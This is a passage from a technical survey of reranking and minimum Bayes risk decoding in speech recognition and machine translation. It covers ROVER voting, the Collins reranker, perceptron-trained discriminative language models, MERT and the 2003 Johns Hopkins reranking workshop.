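Extending the lists to 1,000 candidates didn't help significantly. To find out why the lattice did better, the researchers took word probabilities from the lattice but let the program choose only sentences from the N-best list. The error rate on the first Switchboard set was 37.6%, halfway between the two methods, so half of the lattice's advantage came from better probability estimates and half from having more sentences to choose from. The N-best method's failure on broadcast news probably had to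 do with length, since those recordings averaged 17 words, against eight for Switchboard.

On the first Switchboard set, the share of sentences with at least one error rose from 65.3% to 65.8%, as the theory predicts. The best path through each lattice had a word error rate of 9.5%, so consensus decoding closed only about 4% of the gap between the recogniser and this oracle. MBR decoding uses the recogniser's probabilities more effectively, but it adds no new information about what the speaker said.

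Xu and colleagues later developed a word-by-word method that uses fewer approximations. It starts with one sentence, aligns the lattice to it, replaces each word with the most probable one at that position, and repeats until nothing changes. They proved that each round lowers an upper bound on the expected word error. In their experiments, the method seemed to do slightly better than consensus.

### Voting between recognisers

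Choosing word by word also works when the candidates come from different systems. *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates* (Fiscus, 1997) describes ROVER, a program developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ROVER aligns the outputs of several recognisers and chooses the word at each position by vote. The combined transcript often had fewer errors than any single recogniser's.

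Suppose three recognisers hear the command "Set chart switch resolution to high" and each makes one mistake:

- "Set chart switch resolution to **five**"
- "Set **charts** switch resolution to high"
- "Set chart **which** resolution to high"

The other two recognisers outvote each mistake, so the combined sentence is correct even though none of the three outputs was. This depends on the recognisers making different mistakes. If two of them wrongly output "five", the combined sentence will contain "five" too.

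Goel and colleagues worked out how such voting relates to the MBR rule. If the total loss is the sum of the losses on separate segments of the sentence, the system can minimise the risk of each segment separately. If each segment is a single word that is either right or wrong, the system minimises risk by choosing the most probable word, which amounts to taking a vote weighted by probability. Cutting a sentence into segments makes the computation manageable but rules out some ways of aligning two sentences, so the system may overestimate the number of errors.

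Confusion network combination soon merged ROVER and consensus. It lines up the networks from several recognisers instead of their final transcripts, so a word that every system ranked second can still be chosen. According to Xu and colleagues, it became widely used as a replacement for ROVER.

### From speech to translation

Shankar Kumar and William Byrne brought the MBR rule from speech recognition to translation. Their speech work with Vaibhava Goel at Johns Hopkins University included *Confidence Based Lattice Segmentation and Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding* (2001). Kumar and Byrne's *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004) applied the rule to Chinese-to-English translation.

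Translation needed a different loss, because two good translations can have few words in common. Kumar and Byrne defined losses that use increasing amounts of linguistic information. The simplest compare only the words of two translations. Others also compare how those words align with the source words, or use the grammatical structure of the source and target sentences.

A common loss function was 1 − BLEU, which makes the system pick the translation with the highest expected BLEU. Dyer, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *The CMU-ARK German-English Translation System*, used this loss with 500-best lists for an international evaluation and reported a "small but consistent improvement" over the system's ordinary output. This decoding required nearly 250,000 comparisons per sentence, and they used it only for the translations they submitted, not in their development experiments.

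In 2008, translation researchers extended the rule to lattices, which can hold exponentially many translations. BLEU itself doesn't allow an efficient search over so many, because it combines its counts in a way that can't be split into separate contributions. They therefore replaced it with a simpler score that adds up credit for each short word sequence:

G(y′) = θ₀ × (length of y′) + Σ θ_w × (number of times w occurs in y′) × P(w | x)

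Here w is a sequence of one to four words, P(w | x) is the probability that a translation drawn from the lattice contains w, and the θs are fixed weights. The program computes each P(w | x) once and then searches for the path with the highest total, so it never has to compare two whole translations. Xu and colleagues point out that counting word sequences permits efficient exact solutions that are not available for word error, because counting doesn't require aligning the translations.

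Neural translation systems replaced N-best lists with random samples. A beam search list contains each candidate once, so older systems weighted candidates by their model probabilities. Random samples can be counted equally, since more probable outputs turn up more often. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023) showed in *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* that counting wastes information. In their example, five samples contain three different translations, which occur two, two and one times. Counting gives them weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The model's probabilities for them are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so the weights should be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In their tests, counting needed about twice as many samples to approximate the model's distribution equally well. However, the model's probabilities are biased towards short outputs, which the researchers had to correct for.

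The candidates and the sample used to judge them can also be separate sets. Bertsch and colleagues explain that the sample should represent the model's whole range of outputs, while the candidates should include only good ones. They also warn that faults in the loss affect which candidate is chosen. For example, MBR decoding with BLEU tends to prefer short translations, and later systems that use learned quality metrics also miss some errors.

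### Modern speech recognisers

Although MBR decoding began in speech recognition, beam search remained the usual method for modern recognisers. In *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, Jinnai (2025) tested whether MBR decoding would do better, mainly with OpenAI's Whisper models. The program randomly sampled up to 64 transcripts per recording and output the one with the highest average BLEU against the others. Jinnai avoided word error as the loss because MBR decoding tends to inflate scores on whichever measure it optimises, and word error was the main evaluation measure.

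MBR decoding lowered Whisper-large-v3's word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings from 3.6% to 2.9%, and four samples were enough to reach 3.1%. With so few samples, the method didn't help every model. A small recogniser trained on LibriSpeech had an error rate of 4.2% with beam search, but 5.1% with MBR decoding from four samples and 4.7% from eight.

Jinnai then added background noise as loud as the speech:

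| Test set | Beam search, WER (%) | MBR with 64 samples, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| VoxPopuli (European Parliament) | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| AMI (meetings) | 38.0 | 56.8 |

MBR decoding failed on the AMI meetings because many of the recordings contain only a word or two, such as "yeah" or "hmm". On recordings of fewer than six words, its error rate was much higher than that of beam search. Noise alone doesn't explain the failure, since MBR decoding helped on LibriSpeech at every noise level tested, including noise far louder than the speech. BLEU is a poor measure for very short outputs. It gives "yeah" and "yes" no credit for being similar, so many candidates get the same score and the program has little basis for choosing between them. A loss based on word or letter errors might avoid this problem.

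Jinnai also compared MBR decoding with two other rerankers on 1,000 clean LibriSpeech recordings. Beam search had an error rate of 4.2%. NoRefER, a language model trained to rank transcripts, raised it to 7.3%, and ProGRes, which combines the recogniser's score with that of a large language model, reached 4.3%. MBR decoding reached 3.3%, and the oracle 1.3%. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to both rerankers. NoRefER was trained to compare transcripts from recognisers of different quality, not samples from a single recogniser. ProGRes had done best with GPT-4 in its original tests, but Jinnai had to use Llama-3.

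These results look better than Novosad's, who found no significant benefit from MBR decoding with the recogniser's own probabilities. Much of the difference is probably due to the type of recogniser. Novosad used a CTC model, which predicts a letter or word piece for each short slice of sound and usually gives one option nearly all the probability. MBR decoding needs varied candidates to compare, but when Jinnai sampled randomly from another CTC model, the samples just reproduced its ordinary output unless the temperature was so high that the transcripts became very poor.

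Jinnai used the same method for speech translation, where a model turns speech in one language directly into text in another. For Japanese to English, the method scored 22.5 BLEU, compared with 18.7 for the best beam search. The 22.5 is inflated because the method selects outputs using BLEU, but three other measures of translation quality also improved.

### How quickly more samples help

More samples give a better estimate of each candidate's expected error. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, worked out how quickly this improves the final choice. They use a utility, which measures similarity and runs from 0 to 1, instead of a loss. They define regret as the difference in expected utility between the best possible output and the one the program chooses, judged against the answers that people would give. With probability at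 least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 3√(log(1/δ) / N) + (36/N)√(d log d) + 2 WD

N is the number of samples. WD is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. For large N, the first term dominates the part that depends on sampling. That term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

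The proof assumes that the samples are random draws from the model and that the utility is an inner product. Such a utility represents each text as a list of d numbers, with d at least four, and measures the similarity of two texts by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Some measures based on sentence embeddings have this form, but BLEU doesn't, since swapping the candidate and the reference can change the score. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover Jinnai's speech experiments. Ichihara and colleagues note that it also excludes several of the best translation metrics, including COMET.

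The formula describes the rate of improvement better than its size. Regret cannot exceed 1, but with 64 samples the middle term alone is about 1.3 even for d = 4. For 384-dimensional embeddings, a common size for small models, bringing the first two terms below 1 at 95% confidence takes roughly 2,000 samples. The experiments show useful gains from far fewer samples, so the bound is very loose at the sample sizes people use.

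The distance between the model and human distributions doesn't shrink as N grows. If a recogniser regularly mishears a name, most of its samples will contain the same mistake, and a larger sample will make the wrong name more likely to win. Ichihara and colleagues derive a similar limit for a faulty utility, whose error also remains however many samples the program draws.

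## Rerankers trained on correct and incorrect candidates

Minimum Bayes risk decoding can't correct a recogniser's systematic mistakes. An ordinary language model may not help either, because it is trained on correct text, which doesn't show what a particular recogniser tends to get wrong. Comparing N-best lists with correct transcripts does reveal these errors. In 1992, BBN used this information by training a neural network partly on wrong candidates. Other groups later trained scorers on the words and grammar that distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones.

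### Counting words in right and wrong candidates

Systems with a language-understanding program commonly took the first candidate that the program could analyse, as BBN's did. Rayner, Carter and colleagues at the research institute SRI International sought a better method in *Combining Knowledge Sources to Reorder N-Best Speech Hypothesis Lists* (1994). They had noticed that SRI's recogniser often turned "a list of" into "a list the". If two candidates differed in this way and one was correct, it was nearly always the one with "a list of".

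They turned this observation into a score for any "linguistic item", such as a short word sequence, a grammar rule or a verb paired with its object. Their program takes every pair of candidates for the same utterance in which exactly one is correct and exactly one contains the item. It counts the pairs in which the item is in the correct candidate (g, for good) and those in which it is in the wrong one (b, for bad). The score is

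- d = −log₂[2(b + 1) / (g + b + 2)] if g is larger than b
- d = log₂[2(g + 1) / (g + b + 2)] if b is larger than g
- d = 0 if they are equal.

The fraction (g + 1)/(g + b + 2) estimates the probability that the next occurrence will be good. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near 1/2 when there is little data. An item with one good occurrence and no bad ones scores only 0.58, while one with nine good and one bad scores 1.58, and one with one good and nine bad scores −1.58.

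For each type of item, the program adds up the scores of all the items of that type in a candidate. It then takes a weighted sum of these totals, the recogniser's own score and a few other scores, such as whether the grammar could analyse the sentence at all. It sets the weights in a second pass through the training data.

Rayner and colleagues tested the method on 1,001 spoken questions about air travel from the ATIS collection, with ten candidates for each. They divided the questions into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four.

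| Method | Sentences with an error (%) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 33.7 | 7.4 |
| First candidate the grammar could analyse | 32.2 | 6.9 |
| Recogniser and word-sequence scores | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| Recogniser and grammar-based scores | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| All scores | 29.9 | 6.4 |
| Oracle | 15.8 | 3.0 |

Rescoring the lists with a trigram model reduced sentence errors about as much as the new method did and word errors more (22%, against 13%), but the trigram model had far more training data. The two methods seemed to complement each other. In preliminary tests on lists already rescored by a trigram model, the new method removed about another 7% of sentence errors, not counting harmless differences in wording.

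Over 80% of the item scores were negative. Rayner and colleagues thought the simplest explanation for the method's success was that it learned the recogniser's characteristic mistakes, which often differ from one recogniser to another. Of 88 utterances where the method passed over an acceptable candidate, 14 offered no apparent basis for a better choice, for example because the list had "Minneapolis" and "Indianapolis" in the same place. Gaps in the grammar caused another 44 of the errors.

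The counting scheme slightly generalised one from a 1993 Cambridge master's thesis by M. J. Collins. This is almost certainly Michael Collins, who later brought reranking to parsing, since his Coursera profile lists a Cambridge MPhil. He has also worked on verifiers, and his Google Research page lists a 2024 paper on a benchmark for verifiers of reasoning chains, but that paper came three years after OpenAI's verifier and can't have influenced it.

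### Collins's reranker for parse trees

A parser groups the words of a sentence into phrases and arranges the phrases in a tree. Many statistical parsers built the tree through a sequence of small decisions and multiplied their probabilities. New kinds of evidence were awkward to add because they had to fit into that sequence. A similar problem arises in labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Nearly every sentence has a verb, but a hidden Markov model can use this fact only if each state also records whether a verb has occurred yet, which doubles the number of states. A program given a finished candidate can check it for a verb directly.

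Collins proposed a reranker for parse trees in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (2000), and Collins and Koo (2005) gave the full account in an article with the same title. An existing parser produces the candidates, and the reranker gives each tree x the score

F(x) = α₀ × L(x) + α₁ × h₁(x) + α₂ × h₂(x) + …

L(x) is the log probability from the original parser. Each h is 1 if the tree has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. One feature might be a grammar rule, and another the combination of "president", "of" and "U.S." in a single phrase. Features can overlap, and Collins and Koo used more than 500,000.

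To train the weights α, the program first finds the candidate closest to the tree that human annotators drew. Call it xᵢ₁ for sentence i, and call its rivals xᵢ₂, xᵢ₃ and so on. Training minimises

Loss = Σ Sᵢⱼ × exp(−[F(xᵢ₁) − F(xᵢⱼ)]), summed over all sentences i and all rivals j.

The difference in brackets is the margin by which the best candidate beats a rival. Without its importance weight Sᵢⱼ, a pair adds 0.05 to the loss if the margin is 3, 1 if the two candidates tie, and 20 if the best candidate is behind by 3. Reducing the loss therefore mostly means correcting pairs that are in the wrong order or close to it. The order of the rivals among themselves does not affect the loss.

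The training method, boosting, changes one weight per round, choosing the feature that reduces the loss most. Apart from a small smoothing term, the change is

½ × ln(W⁺ / W⁻)

W⁺ is the current loss from pairs in which only the best candidate has the feature, and W⁻ is the loss from pairs in which only the rival has it. Comparing the two closely resembles SRI's comparison of good and bad occurrences, except that pairs the reranker already orders correctly count for little. When features overlap, as "a list of" and "list of" do, SRI's formula gives both full credit for the same correction, whereas boosting gives the second feature little credit once the first has corrected the pair.

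Collins and Koo trained their reranker on 36,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, with an average of 27 candidates each. They measured accuracy with the F-measure, which combines the share of a parser's phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that it finds. Reranking raised it from 88.2% to 89.75%, removing 13% of the error. After about 90,000 training rounds, only 11,673 features had a nonzero weight.

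Eugene Charniak's 2000 parser was about as accurate and had its richer features built in. Reranking therefore wasn't the only way to use them, but it made new features much easier to add. The two approaches also worked together. Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, found a way to get much better 50-best lists from Charniak's parser and trained a reranker on them.

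### The perceptron update

In 2002, Collins adapted a simpler training method, the perceptron, to this kind of problem. It goes through the training examples one at a time. For each input x, it finds z, the candidate that currently scores highest, and compares it with y, the candidate that should win. If they are the same, nothing changes. Otherwise,

α ← α + Φ(x, y) − Φ(x, z)

Here α stands for all the weights, and Φ(x, y) is the list of feature counts for candidate y. Features that are more common in the right candidate gain weight, those more common in the wrong one lose weight, and those equally common in both keep the same weight.

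Suppose a recogniser proposes "a list of flights" and "a list the flights", with log scores of −11 and −10. The features are all sequences of one to three words, and their weights start at zero. The wrong candidate wins by one point, so the program makes an update:

| Candidate | Recogniser score | Sequences only this candidate has | Change to each weight | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a list of flights (correct) | −11 | of; list of; of flights; a list of; list of flights | +1 | −6 |
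| a list the flights | −10 | the; list the; the flights; a list the; list the flights | −1 | −15 |

The correct candidate now scores nine points higher than the incorrect one. But the update has also penalised "list the flights", which is a valid request. If that request comes next and the program wrongly ranks "list of flights" above it, a second update reverses all but two of the changes. The remaining two, +1 for "a list of" and −1 for "a list the", are together still enough to rank the first pair correctly.

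Roark, Saraclar and Collins (2004), in *Corrective Language Modeling for Large Vocabulary ASR with the Perceptron Algorithm*, give a limit on how many mistakes this procedure can make during training. Suppose some set of weights, scaled to length 1, scores the right candidate at least δ above every rival in every training example. The procedure then makes at most R²/δ² mistakes, where R is an upper limit on the distance between the feature counts of a right candidate and a rival. This limit doesn't depend directly on the number of candidates, which is useful for lattices, where that number can be very large. But more rivals can make δ smaller, and for real data there may be no weights that rank every example correctly. In practice, the program uses the average of the weights over all training steps, because this works better on new sentences.

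### Language models that learn from recognition errors

Roark, Saraclar and colleagues (2004), in *Discriminative Language Modeling with Conditional Random Fields and the Perceptron Algorithm*, trained on 276,726 utterances from telephone conversations, about three million words. Their features were the recogniser's own log probability and the counts of all sequences of one to three words. The resulting model can give a negative weight to a sequence such as "the of", which people hardly ever say but the recogniser produced too often. (In 2000, a group led by Andreas Stolcke had pursued a similar idea with an "anti-LM", a language model estimated from a recogniser's N-best candidates and used with a negative weight.)

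They compared the perceptron with a log-linear model that turns the candidates' scores into probabilities and adjusts all the weights to make the right candidates as probable as possible. The word error rates, in percent, were:

| Method | 2002 set (development) | 2003 set (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 39.2 | 38.2 |
| Perceptron, 1,000-best lists | 38.0 | 37.2 |
| Perceptron, lattices | 37.9 | 36.9 |
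| Log-linear model, 1,000-best lists | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Log-linear model, lattices | 37.4 | 36.5 |

Lists of 1,000 candidates were almost as good as lattices, but shorter lists did worse. The perceptron also selected features, giving nonzero weight to only about 1.4 million of the nearly 44 million different word sequences in the training lattices. The log-linear model did best when it started from those features and their perceptron weights.

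These gains were measured on a simple recogniser that makes a single pass over the recording. Roark, Saraclar and Collins (2006), in *Discriminative n-gram language modeling*, also tried the method at the end of a full system with several passes, where it reduced the error rate from 28.9% to 28.0%. When the final pass used a more detailed acoustic model than the one used to produce the training lattices, the error rate fell only from 27.4% to 26.9%. The gain was probably smaller partly because the new acoustic model made somewhat different mistakes, which would fit the SRI group's view that such mistakes are specific to each recogniser.

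### Why the generator must not have seen the training sentences

A generator makes far fewer mistakes on sentences it was trained on than on new ones. If a reranker's training lists come from those sentences, which are an obvious source because their correct answers are already available, the lists contain too few of the errors that the reranker will later have to correct. They also make the generator's own ranking look more reliable than it will be on new sentences.

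Roark and colleagues avoided this by splitting their transcripts into 28 parts. For each part, they trained a separate trigram model on the other 27 and used it to make the lattices. They kept an acoustic model trained on all the data, because language models are usually much more prone to overfitting. When they trained the perceptron on lattices made without the split, it gave no improvement over the plain recogniser.

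Collins and Koo did the same with their parser. They divided the 36,000 training sentences into blocks of 2,000 and parsed each block with a model trained on the remaining 34,000. This took 18 extra rounds of parser training, which was feasible for the models of the time. The lists came from slightly weaker parsers than the final one, which was trained on all 40,000 sentences.

Overlap between a reranker's own training and test data is a separate problem. In an early version of the SRI experiment, the same speakers appeared in both sets, which made the results look better and word sequences seem the most useful evidence. When Rayner and colleagues put different speakers in each set, most of the benefit came from the grammar-based scores. They suspected that some people had repeated a question after the system misrecognized it, leaving near copies of training sentences in the test data.

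Translation researchers often had the simpler option of setting aside some sentences before training the generator. In *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004) used a translation system trained on about 170 million English words and their Chinese counterparts. They trained their rerankers on 993 other Chinese sentences, with 1,000 English translations of each. Setting sentences aside avoids training the generator many times, but 993 sentences are far too few to set a million weights. Their largest feature set had 56 features, many of them complex models themselves.

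### Exact correctness, closeness and pairwise order

The SRI group counted a candidate as correct only if it matched the transcript exactly. This rule is easy to apply, but a list without a correct candidate contributes nothing to training, and about 16% of their lists had none. The rule also treats a candidate with one harmless difference the same as a nonsensical one.

Collins and Koo used closeness to the reference instead, which let them learn from every list with at least two different candidates. They also set Sᵢⱼ, the importance of each pair, to the difference in closeness between its two trees, so that training penalized confusing a good tree with a terrible one more than confusing two good ones. On the development data, reranking improved their quality score by 1.86% with this weighting and by 1.78% without it.

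Roark and colleagues tested which training target to use when the N-best list lacks the correct transcript. Training towards the candidate with the fewest errors gave a word error rate 0.4 points lower than training towards the correct transcript. A likely reason is that the transcript often contains words that no candidate has, so some updates raise the weights of features that can't affect which candidate is chosen.

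For translation, even the idea of a single best candidate is doubtful. Shen and colleagues had several human translations of each sentence, and one candidate might be close to the first while another is close to the second. Many of the other 998 could be good too, and Collins's loss would push them all down. They tried two alternatives based on rank, with the candidates ordered by an automatic quality measure:

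- Splitting requires every candidate in a top group to score higher than every candidate in a bottom group, and ignores the order within each group.
- Pairwise ordering compares candidates from anywhere in the list, but only if they are at least 20 ranks apart and one rank number is at least twice the other. The required margin between ranks p and q is proportional to 1/p − 1/q. For ranks 1 and 30 this is 0.97, but for ranks 100 and 200 it is only 0.005, since the order of poor translations hardly matters.

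A list of 1,000 candidates contains about 500,000 pairs. To keep this manageable, the program scores each candidate once per sentence and checks all the pairs before updating the weights. *Ranking and Reranking with Perceptron* later developed this into a general framework for parsing and translation.

Shen and colleagues compared the two methods with the usual one at the time, which tuned a few weights directly on BLEU. The BLEU scores on 878 test sentences were:

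| Training method | 6 features | 10 features | Larger combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on BLEU | 31.6 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| Splitting | 31.7 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| Pairwise ordering | 31.4 | 32.7 | 32.9 |

The differences between the methods are not significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.9 points. Adding features made more difference than changing the training signal. With 56 features, however, splitting converged very slowly, and pairwise ordering had not converged after 10,000 rounds.

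The choice made little difference for parsing either. In *Flexible Margin Selection for Reranking with Full Pairwise Samples* (2004), Shen and Aravind Joshi trained on the full ranking of the candidates in Collins's data. They reached 89.5% recall and 90.0% precision, while Collins and Koo, who only compared the best candidate with the rest, reached 89.6% and 89.9%. The training method can matter, though. According to *Re-Ranking*, Duh and Kirchhoff (2008) improved on a log-linear translation reranker by boosting, without adding features.

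Closeness to the reference remained a natural training signal for translation, and a neural reranker used it again in 2021. That year, OpenAI trained its verifier only on whether the final answer was correct. This signal suits school mathematics much better than translation, because a math problem usually has one right answer, even when there are many ways to reach it.

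## The 2003 Johns Hopkins workshop: 16,384 translations of each sentence

The translation lists that Shen, Sarkar and Och used came from a larger project. In the summer of 2003, they and ten other researchers spent six weeks at Johns Hopkins University trying to improve a Chinese-to-English translation system by reranking alone. The system had done best in the 2002 and 2003 evaluations run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, but it still made obvious grammatical mistakes. One headline should have read "Japan to freeze humanitarian assistance to Russia", but the system wrote "Japan to freeze Russia to provide humanitarian aid".

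*Syntax for Statistical Machine Translation*, the team's final report (Och, Gildea and colleagues, 2004), attributes such mistakes to the system's limited information about grammar, which came only from trigram language models and simple statistics about how words in the two languages line up. The team wanted to add information about syntax, but building it into the search would have been a research project in itself. Instead, they had the system produce 16,384 translations of each sentence in advance and tested each new idea as an extra score on the finished lists. Most experiments used only the top 1,000 translations because some scores took so much computation. Parsing the sentences and their candidate translations took over 3,000 hours of computing time.

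### Tuning the weights on BLEU

The system ranked translations with a log-linear model, which Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, had proposed for translation. For a Chinese sentence f and an English candidate e,

P(e | f) = exp[Σ λₘ × hₘ(e, f)] / Z(f)

Each h is a feature, each λ is its weight, and Z(f) makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(f) is the same for every candidate, so the weighted sum alone decides the ranking. IBM's formula, P(F | E) × P(E), is the special case with two features, log P(F | E) and log P(E), each with a weight of 1. The workshop's system started with 12 features. Four were language models trained on different collections of news. Others scored the choice of words and phrases, measured how much the word order had changed, or counted words to keep the translations from coming out too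 short.

The standard method chooses the weights that make the human translations in a training set as probable as possible. There is a single best solution, which a program can find by adjusting the weights in small steps that raise this probability. But those weights don't necessarily give the best BLEU score. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, therefore tuned the weights directly on the quality of the top-ranked candidates, using sentences held out from the system's main training data. Ostendorf and colleagues had done something similar for speech in 1991, tuning five weights on the rank of the correct sentence.

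Tuning on BLEU is difficult because the score depends only on which candidate ranks first for each sentence. Most small changes to a weight leave the top candidates and the score unchanged, but the score jumps when a new candidate takes first place. The program therefore has no slope to follow. The problem also isn't convex, so a search can get stuck at a setting that beats everything nearby but is far from the best. Smith and Eisner (2006) describe such error surfaces as "piecewise constant and riddled with local minima". Smith had been on the workshop team.

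Och's method relies on the fact that if only one weight changes, each candidate's total score is a straight line. Suppose a system has two sentences to translate and is tuning the weight γ of a new feature:

| Sentence | Candidate | Total score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −20 − 9γ | 0 |
| 1 | B | −21 − 6γ | 2 |
| 1 | C | −24 − 5γ | 6 |
| 2 | D | −15 − 7γ | 5 |
| 2 | E | −17 − 6γ | 0 |

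The system's choices change only where the top line for a sentence crosses another. B overtakes A at γ = 1/3, E overtakes D at 2, and C overtakes B at 3. The program therefore has to count the errors only once in each interval:

| γ | Choices | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | A, D | 5 |
| 1/3 to 2 | B, D | 7 |
| 2 to 3 | B, E | **2** |
| Above 3 | C, E | 6 |

A search that started at zero and took small steps would stay at five errors, because the next interval is worse. Checking every interval finds the best one exactly. No value of γ selects both perfect translations, because A is selected only below 1/3 and E only above 2. The system would need another feature to select both.

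Of a thousand candidates, most never come first at any value of γ. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) explains how to discard them. The program sorts the candidates' lines by slope and sweeps from left to right, keeping only the segments on top. It then merges the crossing points from all the sentences and moves through them in order, updating the total at each one. For BLEU, it updates the counts of matching word sequences and the lengths, and computes the score from those.

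The program then repeats the procedure with other weights until no change helps. Each one-dimensional search is exact, but the final combination can still be a local optimum, so the workshop team typically started from 20 different points. New weights can also make the translation system produce candidates that weren't on the original lists. Macherey and colleagues explain that developers translate the tuning sentences again after each round and add the new candidates, because the weights would otherwise overfit the old lists.

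Smith and Eisner proposed smoothing the problem instead. They trained the weights to minimise the expected loss over all the candidates, the same quantity that MBR decoding minimises when choosing a translation. They gradually sharpened the distribution until the top candidate had nearly all the probability.

### The oracle scores

The workshop's test set had 878 sentences, each with four human translations. The system's ordinary output scored 31.6 BLEU. To find the oracle score, the team chose the combination of candidates with the highest BLEU against the four human translations. With 1,024 candidates per sentence, this reached 45.3. (Their search for the best combination was approximate, so the true maximum may be slightly higher.)

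The oracle's score looks less plausible next to the scores of human translators. The team scored each human translation against the other three and got an average BLEU score of 35.8. BLEU scores are lower with three references than with four, because fewer word sequences count as matches. With three references, the system's ordinary output scored 28.3 and the oracle scored 40.0. Taken at face value, these scores imply that a perfect reranker could have beaten professional-quality translations by choosing only from the output of a system that made obvious grammatical errors.

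Och and colleagues recognised that this oracle score was inflated because it used the same human translations to choose the candidates and to grade them. They compared it to asking people to translate a text while showing them the reference translations. In a stricter test, they chose candidates by their similarity to one human translation and scored them against the other three. They repeated this until each of the four translations had been used to choose candidates, then averaged the results.

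| Candidates per sentence | All four references choose, all four score | All four references choose, three of them score | One reference chooses, the other three score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 37.3 | 33.2 | 29.9 |
| 256 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 31.3 |
| 1,024 | 45.3 | 40.0 | 31.7 |
| 8,192 | 48.3 | 42.6 | 32.2 |

With 1,024 candidates, the gain on the three-reference scale fell from 11.7 points to 3.4. Much of the larger gain may have come from matching the references' particular wording, an interpretation that goes further than the team's own remark about inflated scores. Two translators may describe the same event in different words, and a candidate that happens to share one translator's phrases gets a higher score without being a better translation. A longer list contains more of these lucky matches, and if the same references are used to choose and grade candidates,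 every such match counts as an improvement.

The comparison exaggerates this effect somewhat, because a single reference is also a less reliable guide to quality than four. The team made a similar point, calling their stricter estimate "slightly pessimistic". The stricter score also kept rising as the lists grew, although very slowly, so the test doesn't show over-optimisation in the sense of quality falling. (Coverage curves for language models plot a similar oracle for tasks with right and wrong answers.)

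Team members also compared oracle translations with the system's ordinary output by hand, on random samples of 100 sentences, using a checklist of 14 kinds of error, such as missing content words and wrong tenses. The results were inconclusive, and in many cases the oracle translation seemed to have more problems. Both versions were often so poor that they found them hard to analyse.

Och and colleagues estimated from the stricter test that a very good reranker could reach about 35.7 BLEU on the usual four-reference scale, an improvement of about four points, compared with almost 14 with the first oracle. (The scores in the table imply slightly less than 35.7, about 35.3.)

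### What the new features achieved

The team developed more than 450 features in the six weeks. Och, Gildea and colleagues, in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*, report what happened when they added some of the main ones to the system individually:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Original 12 features | 31.6 |
| With IBM Model 1 | 32.5 |
| With a model relating fragments of English parse trees to Chinese words | 32.0 |
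| With a model of word movement based on Chinese parts of speech | 31.8 |
| With a model relating whole English parse trees to Chinese words | 31.7 |
| With a model relating English parse trees to Chinese ones | 31.6 |
| With a combination of features | 32.9 |

The 95% confidence interval was about 0.8 points, and Model 1 was the only single feature with a significant effect. It was also one of the simplest. IBM had published it ten years earlier, and it ignores word order completely. For a Chinese sentence with words f₁, f₂ and so on, and a candidate with English words e₁, e₂ and so on, its score is proportional to

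Πⱼ Σᵢ t(fⱼ | eᵢ)

Here t(fⱼ | eᵢ) is the probability that the English word eᵢ translates as the Chinese word fⱼ. For each Chinese word, the model adds up these probabilities over all the English words. It then multiplies the sums together and divides by a term that depends on the sentence lengths. If a candidate leaves out the translation of an important Chinese word, no English word in it gives that word a high probability, so the word's sum is close to zero and the whole product becomes tiny.

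This helped because the original system often dropped important words. In one case, its first choice was "condemns us interference in its internal affairs", and the version that began with "ukraine" ranked third. The system had learned some faulty phrase pairs in which a word was missing from the English side. It gave the correct pairs a higher translation probability, but its language models gave rare words such a low probability that the shorter version won anyway. Model 1 had no language model, so it didn't have this bias against rare words.

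The Model 1 result depended on having enough data. The system scored 32.5 BLEU when the feature was trained on 30 million English words, but only 30.9 when it was trained on one million, which was lower than without the feature. Models based on parse trees were very slow. The model for whole English trees ran on ten processors for about five days and covered less than 30% of the sentences, all of them short. Breaking the trees into fragments raised coverage to 98%.

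The team combined features by repeatedly adding whichever one improved BLEU the most, which raised the score to 32.9. The final report gives a best score of 33.2 and attributes the whole improvement to combining features, but its results show that the last 0.3 points came from applying MBR decoding to the 32.9 system, with BLEU as the similarity measure. MBR decoding had also added 0.3 points to the original system.

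The total gain of 1.6 points was statistically significant. It closed about 12% of the gap between the original system and the first oracle, but almost 40% of the gap to the more realistic limit of 35.7. Och and colleagues therefore considered it a substantial improvement.

### Why the parser's probabilities didn't help

The team tried using a parser to find ungrammatical translations. Michael Collins's parser gives a probability to each sentence it analyses, and the team added the log of this probability as a feature. Adding it seemed to make the translations significantly worse.

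To find out why, the researchers compared the parser's average log probabilities for three kinds of translation. The system's first choices scored highest, at −147.2, followed by the oracle translations at −148.5 and the human translations at −154.9. Depending on the translator, the human version had the higher probability for only 30% to 46% of the sentences.

This is partly because the probability a parser assigns to a sentence depends on its words as well as its grammar. The machine translations used common words more often and contained fewer words the parser had never seen, so they were more probable even when they were ungrammatical. A human translator who chose a rare but accurate word lowered the sentence's probability.

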